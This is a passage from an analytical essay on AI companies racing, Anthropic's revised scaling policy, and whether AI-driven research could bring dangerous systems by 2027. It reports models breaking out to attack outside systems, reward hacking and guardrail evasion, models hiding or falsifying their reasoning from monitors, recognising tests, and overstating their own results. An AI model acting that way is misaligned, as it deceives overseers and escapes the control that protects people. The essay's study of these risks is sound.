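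Anthropic had already loosened a smaller promise by then. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had originally promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed the system in October 2024. In the same release, Anthropic also applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

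The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the current policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

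Some commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, depend on what competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
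| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list leaves out the situation in the last row, which is the one Coxon describes. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). Being free to pause is much weaker than having promised to, especially for a company whose executives expect to lose ground if it pauses. The first row closely resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, since Anthropic promises to be careful for as long as it has a lead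 to give up.

This is strong evidence for Coxon, because Anthropic names competition as the reason it gave up a safety pledge. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic has since built a model the pledge would have stopped. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a race it expected to get worse, and it says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen".

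There is also a case for the change. Anthropic could always rewrite its own policy, so the old pledge was less firm than it sounded, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure may give the public false comfort. Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of those reports, which should make recklessness easier to spot but don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

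### What the companies did after their models broke out

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had carried out break-ins over the summer. Both companies then said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Business Day. Altman said the breach at Hugging Face had also forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

Nobody has shown that a rushed deadline caused either company's incidents, but Amodei came close to conceding that speed played a part. Mint reported in *'World has to work together...'* that he told CNN developers had "by mistake" included some training environments that encouraged models to cheat and hack. He said a slower pace would give developers more time to find and remove them. This is weaker than Coxon's claim that a company under pressure has to cut corners, but it has the same practical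 implication.

The pauses are also evidence against the simplest version of the race argument. In the two-company example, a company always does better by hurrying when *v* is low, yet OpenAI stopped training without waiting for a deal with its rivals. The example leaves out the consequences of carrying on after a public accident, such as angry customers, new laws and a second breach. A company that pauses briefly at such a moment loses little of its position and may even protect it. Stopping for a year before anything had gone wrong would be much harder.

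Other delays in 2026 are weak evidence of self-restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities too dangerous. These cases show that a government can make both companies wait. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview, which cost it sales, are better evidence of voluntary caution.

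### Models that staff are afraid to release

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

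Her sources described two technical problems. First, more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting round safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it, so a monitor that reads all of it can still miss what the model is doing.

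Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They went further than Coxon, who said in September that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the report as one person's grievance. But the sources are anonymous and were describing a fear about a future decision, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. The sources did not point to a dangerous model that either company had released for money.

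OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It also conceded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model from customers may not slow the race, because a company can still use its best model to build the next one, with fewer outsiders able to see what it does.

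Six days later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is the best counterexample so far to the claim that a listed company in a race cannot restrain itself. Anthropic acted alone, eleven days after its shares began trading, and put off revenue that its new shareholders were presumably counting on.

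However, Anthropic did not stop training. It also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström mocks this by comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

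Amodei called the wait a first small step, and 84 days would be useful if the whole process took only a year. But the wait's short length fits the race argument rather well. Anthropic has been willing to give up sales for an unspecified time and two weeks of research with each new model, but it has not offered to give up its place at the front of the race.

### Amodei's answer to Coxon

Amodei thinks Anthropic should stay at the front, and he gives his reasons most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the day of the release pause. He argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. A careful company at the front can set a commercial example, which he calls a "race to the top", invent safety methods for others to adopt, and publish analyses that help governments oversee the industry. If it stopped, he argues, less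 careful developers would take the lead and it would have much less influence over them.

Amodei also describes how good practices spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

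Evidence beyond his own account supports this. Other leading AI companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic issued its first one in 2023. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. A company with no frontier models would probably not have had that effect on OpenAI.

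These practices are fairly easy to adopt, though. A company can publish a framework or give an evaluator a desk without losing its lead, but it might lose that lead if it delayed for long. Competitors can also influence Anthropic, which gave up its policy's pledge to pause partly because of what they might do. Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company that leads has more influence but "also accelerates the field".

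Amodei's warning about handing the lead to others assumes that they would keep racing just as hard. In the two-company example, if A dropped out and B relaxed enough to be careful, the chance of disaster would fall from 30 per cent to 10. A would then do better by leaving than by racing if it valued B's safe win at more than about 0.64. With several American companies and China in the race, one company leaving would reduce the pressure much less, so his assumption is more realistic than it would be with only two companies. But Anthropic's position near the front must account for some of OpenAI's haste, and vice versa.

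On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Soon afterwards he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and added that Coxon had been criticising the whole industry, not Anthropic in particular. That is a generous reading, since Coxon's first post accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, although he rated Anthropic well above OpenAI.

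Coxon and Amodei largely agree about what the problem is. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, slowing down had made little sense to him because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

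Coxon and Amodei disagree about what to do. Coxon wrote that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, embedded evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have similar access to employees and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, which lets outsiders check what Anthropic is doing but does not slow it down. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments, need others to agree. Coxon also wants coordination, but by November he was asking Anthropic to refuse RSI as well.

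In his interview with CNN, Amodei objected to describing the danger as a single probability, as if humanity were rolling dice. He said the chance of catastrophe is very low on some paths and much higher on others. Going too slowly is one of the bad paths, he said, because "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". In the example's terms, he thinks *v* is low for some rivals, above all authoritarian states. Coxon thinks such fears are sometimes exaggerated.

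Amodei and Coxon also disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Coxon wants the company to stop unless it is extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon thinks that is reason enough to stop, but Amodei sees it as a reason to seek more time while the company keeps building.

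## AI that builds its successors and the 2027 warning

How much time alignment researchers have left depends on how soon AI can take over the work of building AI. Coxon warned that RSI could squeeze decades of research into months and make AI very dangerous by the end of 2027, but he gave no calculation to support this. The part about speed is much easier to check now than when he resigned, because an outside group has since published measurements from inside Anthropic.

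### How AI research works, step by step

A researcher might wonder whether a model learns mathematics faster if it sees the easy problems first. The researcher writes code to sort the training problems from easiest to hardest, trains one small model on the sorted problems and another on the same problems in random order, and compares their scores. If the first model does better, the researcher has to decide whether the difference is real or luck, and whether it would hold for a much larger model. If it is real and would hold, the company sorts the data when it trains its next model.

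RSI in the strict sense is this cycle with no people in it. Each new model starts the next round, which goes faster or produces a bigger improvement.

| Step | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suggests ideas, many at a time | Decide which direction to pursue |
| Write the code | Writes most of it | Steer and correct it |
| Run the experiments | Starts runs and watches them, sometimes for hours | Step in when a run goes wrong, and share out the computing power |
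| Judge the results | Scores anything with a checkable answer | Decide whether a result is real and worth building on |
| Train the successor | Helps with many parts of the process | Make the most important contributions, and decide what to train and release |

Coding has changed the most. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

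Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. At first its engineers wrote everything themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later they let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and dates "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

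Some jobs in the cycle have little to do with code. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, and an AI may not be able to do that for some time. But guesses about which jobs are safe from automation have often been wrong. Designing new algorithms seemed like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, started doing it.

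### Speeding up research and directing it

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic's research has sped up mainly because AI assists people, not because it works alone. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, quotes an Anthropic staff member from METR's investigation who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers who work this way get answers much sooner, but they still direct the work. METR also saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

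According to Anthropic's own count, in early 2026 Claude led almost none of the company's research tasks from start to finish. By August it led 26 per cent of them, but people supervised every one.

AI does much worse when it has to use its own judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed these more open-ended tests, was not surprised by the result.

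Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested a more central part of RSI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Human researchers had recently invented a better way to train models. Epoch gave the same problem to two models that had not seen the method, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

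This test covered only one problem, and Epoch could not test the companies' stronger models. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up, which is more worrying for anyone planning to automate research. If no people were involved, the next round of research would build on those write-ups.

### What a 20-fold speed-up would take

"Decades into months" is a loose phrase, but even a mild version of it, ten years of progress in six months, would require research to go 20 times as fast.

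Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 on coding and experiments and 20 on people deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times as fast.

If AI does a share *p* of the original work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

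| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A 20-fold speed-up therefore needs AI to accelerate at least 95 per cent of the work, however fast the AI is. In the 100-day project, all the human decisions and unavoidable waiting would have to fit into five days. If the AI is 100 times faster, it has to accelerate about 96 per cent of the work.

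By this measure, the tasks that Claude led in August are a modest start. If it had done that 26 per cent of the work instantly and without supervision, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Any speedup beyond that must have come from Claude helping people with the rest of the work.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before. By the same formula, both figures could be right if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest. But the staff were answering informal polls, and when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it warned that people find it hard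 to estimate such gains accurately.

Anthropic's best-known figure, that by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, is harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than code, and every piece of code still needed as much of that other work, they could at most have doubled their output. For output to rise eightfold, coding would have had to fill at least seven-eighths of their time. It seems more likely that they now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before, such as quick tests of doubtful ideas, in which case research has sped up by much less than eight times.

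The same habit can make the formula too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that a project keeps the same mix of tasks. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort may replace one carefully planned experiment with 50 crude ones, and so need less of the human thought that used to slow them down.

AI systems that build their successors cannot easily avoid the need for computing power. If each experiment takes 100 chips for a week, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can run ten experiments a week, even if an AI proposes 1,000 ideas. The AI can help by picking better ideas, shrinking the experiments or making the code more efficient, but each of these has limits.

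Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Training a large model requires a long series of small adjustments, each dependent on the one before, so even clever planning can't cut the time from weeks to minutes. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or one every month or two. If successors keep arriving at that rate, only three to six rounds of the loop would fit in six months.

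METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic, including shortages of computing power, data and new ideas, and saw none that was likely to stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it got more information. Even if METR is right, a shortage could still rule out a 20-fold speed-up without stopping progress or even keeping its pace from doubling.

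### Twice as fast at Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff worked there for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for this work.

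METR's main published evidence comes from an Anthropic index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR plotted the scores by date, including those of unreleased models, and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that, on this measure, Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year.

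Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

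There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. When METR varied its method, the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because its newer ones are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The philosopher Toby Ord also got about 1.4. He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which normally brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for the jump makes the later slope less steep.

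Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that the public could see. This is true, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

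Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the aim is to slow the race. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's word about a company that was about to sell shares.

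Some acceleration is very likely. All of METR's estimates were above 1, and Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced. It is much less certain how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

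### What AI can finish on its own

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", which tracks how much a model can do without help. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and find the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour.

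Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the 13 months to the end of 2027, it would grow about 12-fold, to some 330 hours, or eight working weeks. A model could then finish a fair-sized research project, but only about half the time, and only if somebody could clearly define success.

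Results from real work inside the companies are more mixed. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

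A success rate of 46 per cent at two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly that length, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that tests weighted towards tidy problems have misled forecasters, and that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He is probably right that the 27-hour figure overstates how long a task a company can hand over to AI. But OpenAI's rate doubled in seven months. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic had not published figures in the same detail.

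OpenAI's numbers also show why running the loop is much harder than finishing a task. If a project has five steps, each depending on the last, an agent that gets each step right 46 per cent of the time will get all five right about 2 per cent of the time. Even at 79 per cent per step, it will succeed about 31 per cent of the time. An agent can improve these odds by noticing its mistakes and trying again, but the agents in Epoch's test were not good at judging their own work.

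In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

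Then in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. His remark may reflect a real change since October, but an executive's comment in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's measurements. For now, Google's experience is the best reason to think that AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve faster.

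### How people get from a doubling to 2027

If Anthropic keeps going at twice its old pace, it will make a little over two years of progress in the 13 months to the end of 2027. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, it would make a little over three. Neither is close to decades, but two years is still a lot in this field. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not look things up on the internet. By late 2025, Rodriguez notes, Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours on building an app.

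For decades of progress to fit into months, the speed-up itself has to keep growing. In the scenario Rodriguez describes, Anthropic's last two years' worth of progress took one year, so the next two years' worth might take six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving started in late October 2026 and continued, the six months from late April 2027 would contain ten years of progress. This would match Coxon's warning almost exactly, and the period would end about two months before the end of 2027.

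The fourth step in that six-month period would pack two years of progress into about 11 days, and the fifth into about six. Anthropic currently takes longer than that to train one model. The sequence could still continue, because developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch, but people would need to be almost entirely out of the process by then. The evidence for the halving is also thin, because METR found only one change of slope, in October 2025, though it said it could not rule out much faster acceleration.

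Forecasters have nevertheless taken METR's result seriously. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and later said he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez and Naam both compare events with *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Rodriguez points out that research in the scenario does not double in speed until early 2027, so Anthropic seems to be some months ahead of it. Naam uses OpenAI's data on real tasks and finds that progress is falling behind the scenario.

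Some of the most cited dates come from people in the AI industry. In a 2025 interview with The Guardian, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that people would have to decide sometime between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI train itself, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic avertizează că ne apropiem rapid de un moment critic pentru omenire*. His date and the others below refer to quite different events.

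| Forecaster | Event | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Very advanced and very dangerous AI is possible | End of 2027 | AFP |
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Benjamin Todd | Research at Anthropic is plausibly close to fully automated | End of 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year | Rodriguez |
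| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | The Indian Express |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | An AI can create its own successor with no human involvement | 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 | Hindustan Times |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | People must decide whether to let AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | Antena 3 |

Coxon's date falls within this range, near its early end. Todd reached his dates by extrapolating the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research, which assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first. The last tasks will probably be harder, since people tend to delegate the easiest work first.

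### What Anthropic told investors

Coxon also accused Anthropic of intending to start RSI as early as next year. Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In it, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build models fully autonomously and safely in the foreseeable future.

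The two statements are about different things. Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI helps it make two years of progress in one. This threshold is about speed, and Anthropic could reach it with people involved in every decision. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that research might accelerate a great deal well before anyone fully automated it.

Anthropic was already close to the threshold in the summer. In its public August report, it put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The uncertainty is too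 large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so "about two" would have been a fairer description.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic went further in its last filing before the article appeared, stating that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on the current pace and on what it expects of its next models, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for specific steps by that point, including close monitoring of AI in its own development work and security that makes its models much harder to steal.

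The prospectus contradicts Coxon if he means that Anthropic will take people out of the loop in 2027, though his September thread did not describe any such plan. If he means that AI will lead most of Anthropic's research by then, with people supervising, the company's own figures support him. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, Coxon is right about where Anthropic is heading, but his date is earlier than the company's disclosure supports.

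The words "and safely" also limit what Anthropic told investors. It said what it did not expect to be able to do safely, which is not a promise to refrain from doing it unsafely. Clark's forecast concerns only whether an AI could build its successor, so both could prove correct. In that case, by 2028 Anthropic would have a model able to build the next one without people, but no safe way to let it do so. Anthropic would be under strong competitive pressure to use the model anyway.

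### Why faster progress makes alignment harder

Suppose researchers need six weeks to test a new model thoroughly, and a new model arrives every 12 weeks. If the pace of progress doubles, they finish testing each model just as the next one arrives. If it doubles again, a model arrives every three weeks and helps to build its successor before researchers have finished testing it. Anthropic warned investors of this danger, writing that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

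Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. A model that has learned to cheat on tests might write the tests for its successor, or choose the training data that shapes the successor's aims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that such inherited flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

Alignment research may also speed up less than other AI research. Developers can train models to write better programs because software can immediately check whether a program runs. Nobody has an equally reliable check on whether a model has good aims, and models increasingly recognise the tests that people use instead. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a version of the prospectus in which Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".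 The article also reports that safety work got about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. If experiments have to wait for chips, that share limits how much AI can speed up alignment research.

For AI development to go 20 times faster, all the work that AI does not accelerate, including human checking, has to fit into 5 per cent of the original time. A company that wants to go that fast has to cut the checking or hand it to AI, which means trusting the kind of system it is trying to check.

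Still, speed alone does not make a system dangerous. An AI would also need aims that conflict with people's, enough access to the world to act on them, and nobody able to stop it in time. AI has produced very fast progress in mathematics this year, and faster proofs are not in themselves harmful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for acceleration by mid-July, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. And the models that attacked outside systems over the summer did so without recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

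Faster AI research could make AI safer if it sped up alignment work at least as much as capabilities work. Much of alignment research also consists of code and experiments. Kaplan told The Guardian that he was optimistic about aligning AI up to human level, but worried about what happens once a system as clever as its makers builds a cleverer one, which then builds another. "You don't know where you end up," he said, according to Antena 3's Romanian account of the interview.

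But the people outside the laboratories would not speed up. If AI research went 20 times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 40 years' worth of progress.

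## What could replace or restrain company control

Legislators are slow, but they are the only means most people have to influence how companies build advanced AI. Someone in Ohio who owns no Anthropic shares has no vote on what the company trains, and never agreed to the risk that its own alignment researchers describe.

### Taking a risk with other people's lives

People live with many risks that others create, but they have usually given some kind of permission. A patient signs a consent form before an operation. A pedestrian accepts the risk from traffic less directly. She helped elect the officials who set the speed limit on her street, her family can sue a careless driver, and she uses the roads herself.

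The case for a public decision is that superintelligence has none of these safeguards. Nobody has formally consented to the risk, no legislature has approved one as large as developers describe, and no one would be left to sue after an extinction. The argument holds even if the risk is far lower than Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and it is hard to imagine a government letting a company decide on its own to take that chance with a dam or a vaccine.

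Consent cannot require unanimity, because a single objector could then stop any railway or power station. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* quotes a more realistic standard from an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". This standard leaves open which public has to agree and how to measure their support. A vote in the US Congress would give Americans a say, but not the people of Nigeria or Japan, who would run the same risk.

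Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, some patients would die because of a slowdown, and nobody has asked for their consent either. So the argument from consent is relevant to who should decide about superintelligence, but it can't settle whether anyone should build it.

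Amodei makes a partial concession on that narrower question. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei managing the speed of the race at all, as he proposes to do, and points out that his company is currently winning it.

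### What courts and customers can already do

Companies can reply that they act lawfully, that their products are useful, and that they already answer to outsiders, since customers can leave, injured people can sue, and Congress can pass new rules. This is a good answer for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but a poor one for superintelligence, because customers who cancel a subscription are no safer from it than anyone else. Acting lawfully also proves little where there are few laws. Representative Greg Casar of Texas complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

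The threat of a lawsuit gets weaker as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion, nearly eight times what Anthropic's existing shares were worth at the end of their first day of trading. Damages from a disaster a tenth as bad would wipe out most of the company's value, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger one.

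Insurers often make up for this by charging careless firms more. But Anthropic warned in a filing on 10 November that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Athrappully reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026).

Four non-profits cited that filing two days later when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and argued that the companies were creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs expect the danger to grow as companies hand over more of their research to AI.

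An order of this kind needs no new law, so it could come sooner than any of the other restraints. But it would bind only five companies, and a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at mathematics and worse at something else. The judge would also have to decide whether unreleased models count when identifying a company's best current model.

Other cases are narrower. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November. It also reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can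 ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so the order would amount to a ban for now.

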